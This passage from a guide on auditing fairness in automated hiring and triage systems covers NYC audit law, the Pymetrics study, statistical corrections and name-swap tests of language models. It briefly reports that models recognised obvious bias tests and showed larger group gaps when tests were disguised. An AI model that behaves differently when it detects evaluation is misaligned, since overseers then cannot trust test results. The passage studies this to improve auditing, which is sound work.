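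Collecting data for longer narrows the interval if the system stays the same. Merging small groups also narrows it, but can hide a problem that affects only one of them. If the hospital sees ten urgent deaf patients in a year, it will learn very little from a percentage, but a senior nurse could read all ten records.

### When nobody recorded the group

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 audits published under the New York law and found that 83% lacked data on race or sex for some applicants. Several lacked it for more than half. To see how much the missing data could affect the results, the researchers assumed that everyone with missing data belonged to one group, then calculated that group's selection rate if the software had rejected all of these applicants and if it had selected them all.

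In another example from the city's rules, the software selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, for a selection-rate ratio of 0.84. Another 250 people have no recorded race or sex. If all 250 were Black, the selection rate for Black applicants could be anywhere from 170/640 to 420/640, and the ratio anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27. A milder assumption is that the 250 have the same racial mix as everyone else, so about 38 are Black. The ratio could then be between 0.77 and 0.94, a range that still includes the four-fifths threshold.

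Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the published ratios could fall below 0.8 under the extreme assumption and 28% under the milder one. They had only the published summaries. An auditor with the original data knows how many of the unknown applicants the software selected, and can therefore calculate a narrower range.

Race can be inferred from names and addresses to fill the gaps, but errors in the inference often make a disparity look smaller. Suppose an employer selects 40% of Black applicants and 60% of white applicants, the two groups are the same size, and the inference is wrong for a random quarter of each. The rates for the inferred groups will be 45% and 55%, so the ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.82 and the employer appears to pass. But the errors may not be random. If the method mostly recognises Black applicants with distinctive names, and employers treat those applicants worst,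 it could exaggerate the gap. Inference also creates a sensitive record that people haven't agreed to and may be unable to correct.

New York City bars inferred data from these audits, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. Auditors without enough real data may use test data, for which the department sets no requirements. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit whose scores came from a random number generator, so its results did not show how the tool treats people.

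Asking people directly is usually better, as long as the form explains the purpose and the answers stay hidden from whoever makes the decision. For its main comparison, the hospital can use the call log that the telephone interpreting service already keeps. The log leaves out patients who needed an interpreter and never got one, so the hospital should also record each patient's preferred language on arrival.

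### Pooled and separate rates

After choosing the groups, an examiner must decide whether to compare them across the whole organisation or separately for each job, ward or site. Suppose an employer uses the same vendor's software for two jobs, each with 200 Black and 200 white applicants.

| | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 120 of 200 (60%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 0.67 |
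| Job B | 40 of 200 (20%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 0.50 |
| Both jobs | 160 of 400 (40%) | 160 of 400 (40%) | 1.00 |

The pooled rates are identical, but job A fails the four-fifths rule to the disadvantage of white applicants, and job B fails it to the disadvantage of Black applicants. A Black applicant rejected for job B is not helped by someone else getting job A.

Pooling results from two jobs can also produce a racial gap that exists in neither job. Suppose the software accepts half of all applicants for job C and a tenth for job D, whatever their race. If 100 Black applicants apply for C and 300 for D, while 300 white applicants apply for C and 100 for D, the employer selects 20% of Black applicants overall and 40% of white applicants. The software treats both groups alike within each job, but the employer might still ask why so few Black people apply for job C.

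Analysing each job separately can leave samples too small to be useful, since 400 applicants spread over 20 jobs is an average of only 20 per job. A reasonable compromise is to analyse the data at the level where the hiring criteria are set, and to pool only the jobs that share them.

In Barcelona, women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that chance could explain. But for full-time jobs, the agency shortlisted 9.0% of women and 11.9% of men, a ratio of 0.76. Women did slightly better than men for part-time jobs. The ratio was 0.79 for middle-salary jobs and about 1 for low-salary ones. Galdón-Clavell, whose firm Eticas carries out such audits, had no data on candidates' qualifications, the search terms staff used or how the commercial platform ranked candidates. The audit therefore can't show whether the platform, the staff or differences between the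 candidates caused these gaps.

### The Pymetrics study

The largest study of this problem concerns Pymetrics, a company whose software screened job applicants through online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Pymetrics had no power to veto the results.

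Applicants played 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each employer, Pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in the Pymetrics database. The model gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as a recommendation. The researchers treat the other applications, about 42%, as rejections, because employers with thousands of applicants are unlikely to look at them.

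Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of applications from Black people and 58.3% from white people. The ratio of 0.90 was reassuring, as were the results of an earlier analysis by Pymetrics staff. Bommasani and colleagues then separately tested each position for which at least 30 applicants had reported their race. They counted adverse impact when a group's recommendation rate failed the four-fifths rule and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

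| Group | Pooled rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications going to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.46%) | 0.82% |

The researchers could test 772 of the 1,746 positions for Black applicants, and the 10.62% is a share of those 772. The positions in that 10.62% attracted many applications, which is why they account for a quarter of Black people's applications. The researchers also found adverse impact against women in 17 positions and against men in one.

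The 25.87% doesn't mean the software discriminated against a quarter of Black applicants, because it recommended some of those who applied to the 82 positions, and others would have been rejected under any system. If it had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most favoured group, 11,513 more of their applications would have gone forward, or about 29% of the 39,986 they sent there.

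The study also doesn't identify what caused the gaps. The researchers had no independent measure of how well applicants would have done the job or whether the scores predicted performance, and they couldn't see how Pymetrics had developed each model. The gaps might come from the games, from the employees chosen as examples, or from differences between the people who applied. Under US law, adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation but not to decide its outcome.

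Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary for general readers by the same researchers, is less careful than their paper. It states that the tools "increase racial bias", but the paper does not compare the tools with what these employers would have done without them. It also states that 26% of Black applicants applied to the affected positions. In the paper, 26% is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to those positions, and the share of Black applicants who applied to them is 30.7%.

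About 60% of applicants had no recorded race, and the researchers did not infer it. They expect their figures to understate the problem, partly because many positions had too few applicants of known race to test. That seems right for the number of positions with a problem, but the selection rates could be too high or too low if applicants who report their race differ from those who don't.

### Chance findings across many positions

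If two groups were treated identically in each of 772 positions and an examiner tested each position at the usual 5% level, about 39 would show a statistically significant gap by chance. The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. It makes even one false positive unlikely, but it misses many real gaps.

Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which tolerates a few false alarms. The examiner lists the tests in order of their p-values (the probability of a gap at least as large if there were no real difference), smallest first. The limit for each test is its rank divided by the number of tests, times 5%. The examiner finds the last test whose p-value is within its limit, then accepts that test and all those above it. Suppose an employer tests ten jobs and four of them have p-values above 0.2. These are the other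 six:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.005 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.030 |

Without a correction, all six jobs count as findings. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps four and Bonferroni keeps two. In the Pymetrics data, the correction reduced the number of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants from 136 to 82, and the number with adverse impact against Hispanic applicants from 46 to 6. Benjamini–Hochberg aims to keep false alarms to about 5% of findings, or roughly four of the 82.

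The researchers note that the uncorrected figures may matter just as much to a regulator, who can investigate a single position. This is true if a complaint led the regulator to that position. If the regulator chose it because it had the worst figure among hundreds, chance may still explain part of the gap, and the best check is to test the next year's applicants. Naming the main comparisons in advance also helps. The hospital could commit to comparing patients who need an interpreter with those who don't, and treat everything else it finds as a lead to follow up.

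### Rejection by every employer

Some harms are visible only across employers. Kathleen Creel, one of the Pymetrics researchers, told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that an algorithmic monoculture exists when one algorithm dominates a sector or, more typically, when similar algorithms make similar decisions. A person rejected by one model may then be rejected everywhere they apply.

About 10% of people who applied to four positions through Pymetrics got no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected the average 42% of applicants, the figure would have been about 3%. Only 522 people applied to ten positions, and 4% of them, about 21 people, got no recommendation. Bommasani and colleagues still found more repeated rejection than independent decisions would produce when they used each position's actual rejection rate instead of the average.

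Some applicants are weaker than others, so separate employers would often reject the same people even without a shared vendor. The researchers compared their results with an experiment that had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, where repeated rejection matched the independent baseline. But that experiment used applications designed to be about equally appealing, so it lacked the differences in quality that would lead separate employers to agree. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the excess is due to the shared vendor, and the researchers acknowledge that they lack a measure of applicants' quality.

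How the system worked is better evidence of a shared cause. Pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad session could count against someone for most of a year. Positions at different companies also shared 42 of the models. An applicant who was scored twice by the same model got the same score both times, although this happened to few people.

The researchers also ran 939 applicants through 495 models. At least 52 models recommended each applicant, but applicants would have needed to apply to about 25 positions to bring their risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent. No employer could discover this from its own records. A regulator would need the vendor's data, with each applicant's results linked across employers.

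### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, forbids employers to use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor must report selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law doesn't require these figures for age or disability. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls the audit a "disparate impact audit" because the law requires a check for only one kind of bias. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules don't specify whether the audit covers only the tool or the whole decision process around it.

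The city's guidance on pooling allows the problem that the Pymetrics study exposed. According to DCWP, an audit may combine data from several employers, even if they hired for different types of positions. An employer may rely on such an audit if it contributed data or is using the tool for the first time. The employer with jobs A and B could therefore publish a ratio of 1.00 and comply. Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring each position separately, though they acknowledge that this may contradict the city's worked example. The law also doesn't require an employer to change or stop using a tool after a poor result, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

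Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify the job in 62% of the published audits, and they often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Some employers' reports contained identical results. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues explain that an earlier 96% pass rate refers to individual ratios in 13 reports, although Galdón-Clavell describes it as the share of published audits that passed.

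The state comptroller concluded in December 2025 that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). That may change. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with more money and staff, a new research division and a more aggressive commissioner, and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use.

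The law sets only a minimum, so an employer can ask its auditor for more. The most useful addition would be a table with a row for each position, showing the number of applicants in each group, the number whose group is unknown, and each group's selection rate with its margin of error.

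## Testing language models under realistic conditions

A table with a row for each position can show an employer which positions have a gap, but not whether the software is responding to race or to something else that differs between the applicants. Similarly, if the hospital's triage assistant gives urgent patients a lower level when they need an interpreter, the cause may be their shorter notes, a different mix of illnesses, or the word "interpreter" itself.

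A correspondence experiment helps separate these causes. The tester submits cases that are identical except for a signal of group membership, such as a name, so a consistent difference in the answers must come from the signal. Economists have long used the method on human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes the best-known example, a 2004 experiment in Boston and Chicago in which invented résumés with typically white names received 50% more callbacks than those with typically Black names. The later experiment used as a comparison in the Pymetrics study found a gap of 1.6 percentage points within the same employers. A tester can easily give a language model the same application under hundreds of names.

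### Running the experiment

A realistic test first needs a set of realistic cases. For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used a public records request to obtain 1,373 applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. They kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview, and transcribed the interviews with software.

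Next, the tester varies the details that signal race and gender. The researchers removed names, titles, pronouns, colleges and details that might contradict a new identity, such as a mention of a husband. They then wrote eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders. Each group had twenty names, so one unusual name couldn't skew the result. The researchers also asked the models to state each applicant's race and gender, and in most cases more than 90% of the answers matched the intended group. Without this check, the models might have shown no gap only because they hadn't picked up the signal.

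The tester should give the model the same prompt, documents and selection rule that the organisation will use. A school that interviews everyone who scores 4 or 5, for example, needs to know the gap between groups at that cut-off. Gaebler and colleagues estimated that, among real applicants, a cut-off of 5 favoured Black and Hispanic applicants, while a cut-off of 4 favoured white applicants. Both estimates were imprecise.

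A model's choice between two candidates may depend on which comes first, and it may change when the same prompt is run again. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) therefore ran every version of a comparison 20 times, ten with the altered candidate first and ten with it second. Repeated runs make each answer more reliable, but they don't add new cases. A test that runs ten résumés 20 times each still covers only ten résumés, and its margin of error has to reflect that.

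Finally, the tester calculates the effect and its interval. Suppose the hospital takes 400 old notes about urgent English-speaking patients and adds "history taken through a telephone interpreter" to a copy of each. The assistant's levels for the two versions might look like this:

| | Too low with the added words | High enough with the added words |
|---|---|---|
| Too low in the original | 80 | 16 |
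| High enough in the original | 40 | 264 |

The assistant gives too low a level to 96 of the original notes (24%) and 120 of the altered ones (30%). Only the 56 notes on which the two answers differ tell the hospital anything about the gap. If b is the number that became too low (40), c the number that stopped being too low (16) and n the number of notes, then:

gap = (b − c)/n = 24/400 = 6 percentage points

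margin of error = 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n = 1.96 × √(56 − 1.44)/400 = 3.6 points

The true gap plausibly lies between 2.4 and 9.6 points. An analyst who treated the two sets as 800 unrelated notes would get a margin of error of 6.1 points and might wrongly attribute the gap to chance.

This experiment measures the effect of mentioning an interpreter, so it doesn't replace the hospital's plan to measure the effect of missing symptoms by shortening old notes.

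### How added detail can reveal a gap

A model that shows little bias in a simple experiment can show more in a realistic one. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, started with a design from earlier studies. They gave models 111 information technology résumés, changed the names to signal race and gender, and asked for a yes or no on interviewing each candidate. Every prompt also warned against bias, in one of four wordings that ranged from a short legal reminder to a detailed set of fairness principles. In this setting, the gaps between groups were close to zero.

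The researchers then added the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page, as a real employer might. With Meta's details in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended Black candidates for interview 6 to 9 percentage points more often than white candidates with the same résumés. For Mistral Small, the gap grew from 2 points to 11. The largest gap in any setting was 12 points when averaged over the four warnings, but with some individual warnings, gaps reached 15 points.

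All the gaps favoured Black over white candidates or women over men, though the gender gaps were generally smaller. Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's statements about welcoming people from all backgrounds caused the gaps, but gaps of a similar size remained after they removed every such phrase. Details from General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same direction.

Small changes to the prompt had effects that were hard to predict. When the three commercial models had to explain their reasoning before answering, the gap under Meta's description disappeared. It returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. If an employer tested the system in a quiet month and added the stricter rule in a busy one, the test result would no longer hold.

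The researchers searched the written explanations for keywords and had GPT-4o review them, but neither method found any mention of race or gender. They also examined Claude 4 Sonnet's longer reasoning on 63 résumés for which changing the group had changed the decision, and again found no mention. A manager who reads a sample of explanations could therefore miss a ten-point gap.

Karvonen and Marks also tried editing the models' activations, the long lists of numbers that represent text inside a language model. They averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about white people, and took the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents race. They did the same for gender. Then, as a model read a résumé, they moved its activations to the midpoint along each direction. Gaps usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5, while scores on a general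 knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The edit requires access to the model's internals, so vendors and users of open models can make it, but an employer that rents a closed model cannot.

The tests still left out much of a real hiring process. Most prompts had no detailed job description, and the résumés came from one field. The models also date from mid-2025 or earlier.

### Tests that found smaller gaps

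Gaebler and colleagues tested eight models from 2024 or earlier on the teaching applications. The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white ones. For one model, GPT-3.5, the researchers also reworded the prompt, added federal anti-discrimination guidance, removed the interviews, and replaced the diverse Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. The pattern held each time, so it was less sensitive to such changes than the gaps in the company tests. A later version of the study covered 11 models, and the differences were often just a few percentage points, according to the Wharton School's online publication, Knowledge at Wharton.

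In January 2026, the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, published a broader set of tests in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (Rozado, 2026). Rozado had 20 models choose between two people in 24 situations. Half were favourable to the person chosen, such as a promotion, and half were unfavourable, such as an eviction. Each model received each pair of documents twice, with the gender or ethnicity labels swapped the second time. In favourable situations, the models chose the woman 56.4% of the time, and the difference was statistically significant in all of these situations except medical triage and organ transplants.

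Most models showed no significant ethnic difference. Across all of them, white candidates were slightly less successful in favourable situations, but this effect disappeared when Rozado removed the explicit ethnicity label and left only the names. The order of the candidates mattered more. In the favourable gender tests, the models chose the first person listed 57.2% of the time. Because of the label swap, women and men came first equally often, so order can't explain the gender gap. That balance isn't guaranteed in real use. For example, if an employer's software listed applicants alphabetically, some surnames would have a lasting advantage.

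Two studies include models from 2026. Gao and colleagues paired invented Black and white candidates for 6,006 real job postings and asked for a one-word decision on each. Three of the four 2026 models favoured Black names, by 0.7 to 1.6 points, and GPT-5.4-mini showed no detectable gap. (The study's only model from 2023 favoured white names, so a result may not carry over to another version.)

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They tested hiring, lending and medical triage, and asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring decisions, the racial gap was 0.2 points, with an interval that included zero.

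These results are encouraging, but neither study repeated the conditions under which the earlier models had failed. Both used short prompts that didn't describe the company's culture or tell the model to accept only the top 10%. An employer with a longer prompt would have to test it.

### Why the results disagree

The five studies differ in several ways at once, so comparing their headline results can't show which difference matters most.

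| Study | Cases | What the model had to do | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaebler and colleagues | 801 real teaching applications | Rate one person from 1 to 5 | Moderately higher ratings for women and minorities |
| Karvonen and Marks | 111 résumés, with company details | Say yes or no to an interview | Gaps of up to 12 points favouring Black and female candidates |
| Rozado | 1,200 documents written by models | Choose one of two people | Women chosen 56.4% of the time in favourable situations; tiny or no ethnic differences |
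| Gao and colleagues | Invented candidates for 6,006 real postings | Say yes or no to a callback | In 2026 models, no racial gap or up to 1.6 points favouring Black names |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | 12 invented profiles in each of three fields | Rate, decide or rank | No group difference after correction |

Experiments that change one feature at a time are better evidence. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) asked 14 models to judge appeals for financial help. The models favoured minorities when they rated appeals one at a time, but penalised some groups when they ranked appeals side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and triage but didn't find it. When they reran Lukk's materials on their own models, both effects were in the original direction, but the estimates were too imprecise to confirm them. The format may therefore matter only for some kinds of case.

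Forcing a choice can also magnify a slight preference. If two candidates are nearly equal and the model cannot declare a tie, it may choose by gender or position. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, and when four applications were identical except for names from four racial groups, the models tied them every time. This result is weak evidence about race, because the models also tied every set in which only a hobby or neighbourhood differed.

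Sets of applications that differ only in the applicants' names are easy to recognise as tests. When asked in an open question what the request was for, the models described 89% of these sets as checks for fairness or bias. The figure fell to 2% when the applications also varied in quality. Lukk found that gaps between groups, though small overall, were several times larger in disguised tests than in obvious ones. Testers should therefore mix cases of different quality and balance the groups across quality levels.

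That balance is easy to get wrong. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's side tests, applications with Black names averaged 3.01 out of 5 and those with white names 3.43. The schedule had attached Black names to weaker applications more often, which made it look as if the reworded prompt had created a racial gap. After the researchers assigned the names evenly, the averages were 3.23 for Black names and 3.17 for white names.

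The bias a test finds can also depend on which output it measures. In Gao and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini recommended women for a callback 1.85 points more often than men. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model's salary estimates, which averaged $899 higher for the male version of a résumé. Part of that difference came from descriptive words, since the researchers had called some women "understanding" and some men "technical". When they used identical words for both, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter. An employer that uses one model to choose candidates and suggest their pay has to test both uses.

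When an employer is more selective, the same preference in a model's scores can produce a smaller gap between two groups' interview rates but a lower ratio between them. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and a model adds a tenth of a standard deviation to one group's scores. If an employer interviews 50% of the other group, it will interview 54% of the favoured one, a gap of 4 points and a ratio of 0.93. If it interviews 10% of the other group, it will interview about 11.9% of the favoured one. The gap is then only 1.9 points, but the ratio is 0.84, much closer to the four-fifths threshold.

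A study that finds no gap also has to show that it could have found one. Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings and checked whether their method recovered them. The method measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but couldn't reliably distinguish disparities of 0.10 or 0.05 from zero. Their result therefore rules out large gaps in those rankings, but not small ones.

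### Standard benchmarks and realistic tasks

A correspondence experiment on real files takes work, so a buyer may prefer to rely on a vendor's score on a published bias benchmark. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, tested whether such scores predict bias in ordinary use. They call many benchmarks "trick tests" because these benchmarks use contrived situations to provoke a biased answer. One gives the model a sentence in which a physician hires a secretary because "he" or "she" is overwhelmed with clients, then asks whom the pronoun refers to. Another starts a sentence with "accountant is" and compares how likely the next word is to be male or female.

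For comparison, the researchers had seven models write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users, and exercises for people learning English, each about someone in one of 40 occupations. They used three measures of bias. The stereotype measure shows how far the characters' genders follow the usual pattern for each job. For the other two, let p(m) and p(f) be the shares of texts about an occupation that feature a man and a woman:

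neutrality = average of |p(m) − p(f)| over all occupations

skew = average of p(m) − p(f) over all occupations

If a model portrayed every nurse as a woman and every engineer as a man, the skew over these two jobs would be 0, which looks perfect, but the neutrality score would be 1, the worst possible.

Of the three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, the middle one was the least biased on all three benchmark measures. On the realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons (three tasks with three measures each), while a model picked at random would average three. Results also differed among the realistic tasks, so a good result on bedtime stories doesn't imply a good result on the language exercises.

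The study is small, uses old models, and covers only gender and occupation. Its prompts were the researchers' guesses at what users type. But the problem persists in at least one newer model. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) reports that a decision-making task and a sentence-completion task about the same groups would lead to opposite conclusions about bias in GPT-5.4-mini. A benchmark can still help a developer compare versions of a model on the behaviour it measures, but a hospital or employer shouldn't accept the score as evidence about its own use of the model.

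### What changing a name can't show

Keita and colleagues cite research showing that a name suggests a person's education, income and citizenship as well as race, so a model that marks down a name may be responding to any of these. Using many names helps only a little. Vohra and Ravikiran found that leaving out any one of their 40 name pairs barely changed the results, so no single name was responsible. But if most of the Black names in a test suggest a poorer background than the white ones, testers still can't tell whether the model is responding to race or class. They can add white names that are more common in poorer families, or state the candidate's background in every version.

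A model may also treat groups differently without using names. Gaebler and colleagues found that removing names and pronouns from the real applications had little effect on the differences in selection rates, and that models could still infer race and gender from the remaining text. Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, masked the personal details in about 10,000 real pairings of a candidate with a job. GPT-4o gave a score at or above its median to 76.6% of Asian candidates and 59.3% of Native American candidates, a ratio of 0.77. The researchers work for Eightfold, which sells hiring software, and report a much better ratio for their own product. Nobody can tell from their data how much of the gap reflects differences in qualifications. Even so, a test that only swapped names would have missed the gap, so an examiner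 should also compare selection rates among real applicants.

Many tests cover only race and gender. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) stated each candidate's characteristics outright. Models trained to follow instructions selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others. Bone and colleagues compared ten models before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and found that the trained versions were 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants. An employer that tested only for race and gender might wrongly conclude that its software favours disadvantaged groups in general.

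Invented cases may be tidier than real ones. Rozado names this as a main limitation of those tests, because language models wrote all the documents. Real applications vary in format, and men and women may describe similar achievements differently. However, *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found a strong correlation between bias measured on synthetic and on real data. Invented cases therefore seem a reasonable way to search for problems cheaply, if the tester confirms the important findings on real files.

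A gap between groups in a model's output can grow or shrink in the final hiring decisions, because recruiters may overrule the model or read only the first ten names on its list. The same can happen when judges use risk scores.

### A checklist for judging a test

A test that uses the wrong prompt, or is too weak to detect a gap that matters, can't show that a system is unbiased, however many requests it includes.

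| Question | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Did the test use the system as people will use it? | The same model version, full prompt, documents and cut-off |
| Where did the cases come from? | Real files from the setting, or invented ones checked against a real sample |
| How did the tester signal group membership? | Many names per group, other signals besides names, and a check that the model picked them up |
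| Which groups are missing? | A stated reason for leaving out age, disability or language |
| Did each group get equally strong cases? | Every case under every group's names, or equal average quality |
| Did the tester control for order and chance? | Each group equally often in each position, repeated runs, and a margin based on the number of distinct cases |
| Could the test have found a gap that matters? | The smallest detectable gap, or a planted one that the test recovered |
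| How many comparisons did the tester make? | A main comparison chosen in advance and a correction for the rest |
| Was it obvious that this was a test? | Cases of varying quality instead of identical copies side by side |
| Does the result survive small changes? | Separate results for each prompt and output, as well as the average |
| What happens to real people? | Selection rates for actual applicants or patients, and a plan to follow what staff do with the output |

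## Checking a system in another country, language or community

Suppose the hospital tests its triage assistant on real files, with the full prompt, and finds only a small undertriage gap. A partner hospital in Lagos, Nigeria, then asks whether it can rely on that result. The software would be the same, but three things could differ. Urgent illness might be more or less common because the mix of patients is different. Inputs might relate differently to outcomes, so that the same fever or the same phrase in a note indicates a different level of risk. Categories might also have a different social meaning, so that the people most likely to be treated unfairly belong to groups the first hospital never compared.

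### A different mix of people

Suppose a program that checks chest X-rays for tuberculosis flags 80% of people who have the disease and 10% of people who don't. A specialist chest clinic uses it first, and then a health department uses it to screen a whole town.

| Per 1,000 people | Chest clinic | Town screening |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 20% | 2% |
| Correct flags | 160 of 200 | 16 of 20 |
| Wrong flags | 80 of 800 | 98 of 980 |
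| Share of flags that are wrong | 80/240 = 33% | 98/114 = 86% |

The program is equally good at telling sick people from healthy ones in both places, but in the town most of the people it flags are healthy. In the earlier notation, where p is the base rate, the false discovery rate is:

(1 − p) × FPR / [(1 − p) × FPR + p × TPR]

To bring the share of the town's flags that are wrong back to 33% while still finding 16 of the 20 cases, the program could make only eight wrong flags, a false positive rate of 0.8%. Raising the threshold for a flag would reduce the number of wrong flags, but the program would also miss more people with the disease. The health department would probably do better to give everyone flagged a second test before telling them anything alarming.

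An examiner can make a rough estimate of the new base rate before anyone has confirmed a diagnosis. If q is the share of people flagged, then:

p = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the town, the program flags 11.4% of people, so the estimated base rate is p = (0.114 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 2%. This estimate holds only if the error rates are the same as before, and when a condition is rare, small differences in them can greatly alter the result. If the local false positive rate were 11%, the same share of flags would give a base rate of 0.6%. The share of cases found may change too, because screening picks up earlier and milder disease, which is harder to see on an X-ray.

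### Inputs that mean something else

Reweighting the old results can often correct for a change in the mix of people, but it doesn't help when the meaning of the inputs changes. Malaria is common in Nigeria, so a high temperature there suggests different illnesses than it does in a country without malaria. Suppose also that at the first hospital an ambulance brings anybody who calls, while in Lagos most seriously ill patients arrive by car. An assistant that has learned to treat arrival on foot or by car as reassuring would then underestimate how ill many of them are.

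A speaker's accent can also give a model useful local information. *MMA-ASIA* (2025), a test of knowledge about Asian cultures, compared models' answers to questions spoken in standard English and in national accents. Alibaba's Qwen answered better with the local accent in six country settings, and Google's Gemini did so in five. Qwen's accuracy rose by 2.8% with an Indonesian accent and by 3.6% with a Japanese one. This is probably because the training data contained accented English alongside local names and topics, so the accent was a clue to which country the question was about. Training a model to ignore accents might remove this advantage.

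A correction for unfairness can depend on local conditions. Suppose the clinic examines patients from the east side with an older scanner, which raises all their scores by half a standard deviation. The developer sets a higher threshold for them, and the program then flags 10% of healthy people and 80% of sick people on both sides of town. Another clinic buys the program but has only new scanners. With the higher threshold still in place, the program flags about 4% of healthy east-side patients and only 63% of sick ones, so a correction meant to remove a disparity now causes one.

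Yuzhe Yang and colleagues looked for this kind of failure in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024). The study covered skin images, eye images and X-rays, including six collections of chest X-rays. The models used signs of a patient's demographic group as a shortcut in diagnosing disease. Correcting for this closed the gaps between groups on data from the original source, but the fairest models there were often not the fairest on data from elsewhere. Models that encoded less demographic information tended to do better in new places. A hospital choosing between two products should therefore give more weight to results from outside the developer's own data.

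Some comparisons between models give similar results across datasets. *VIBE* (2026) measured how much speech models' answers change with the speaker's accent, then repeated the test on recordings with different first languages and different sentences. The models ranked similarly in both tests (a rank correlation of 0.76), and DeSTA was the most biased each time. The second dataset had only 24 speakers, and the researchers didn't compare the size of the gaps across the two datasets. A ranking like this can help a buyer choose a product, but the buyer still has to measure the gap among local speakers.

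### Categories with another meaning

Caste is a hereditary social rank that affects marriage, work and housing in India and among people of South Asian descent elsewhere. A test that covers only race and gender does not measure caste bias. In *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021), Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues argue that methods of examining fairness made for the West rest on assumptions that often fail in India. They base this on 36 interviews and an analysis of systems in use. One assumption is that the data represent people reliably. If several women in a family share one phone, for example, a lender that scores phone use may mistake them for one person. Because the argument relies on expert accounts, it gives reasons to expect failures but does not show how often they occur.

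The University of Washington (2024) reported that seven of eight language models generated significant amounts of biased text in conversations about race and caste, especially caste. It also found that open-source models did much worse than two ChatGPT models. All eight models are now old, but the comparison still gives a reason to test for caste bias separately, because a model that had passed a test on race could have failed one on caste.

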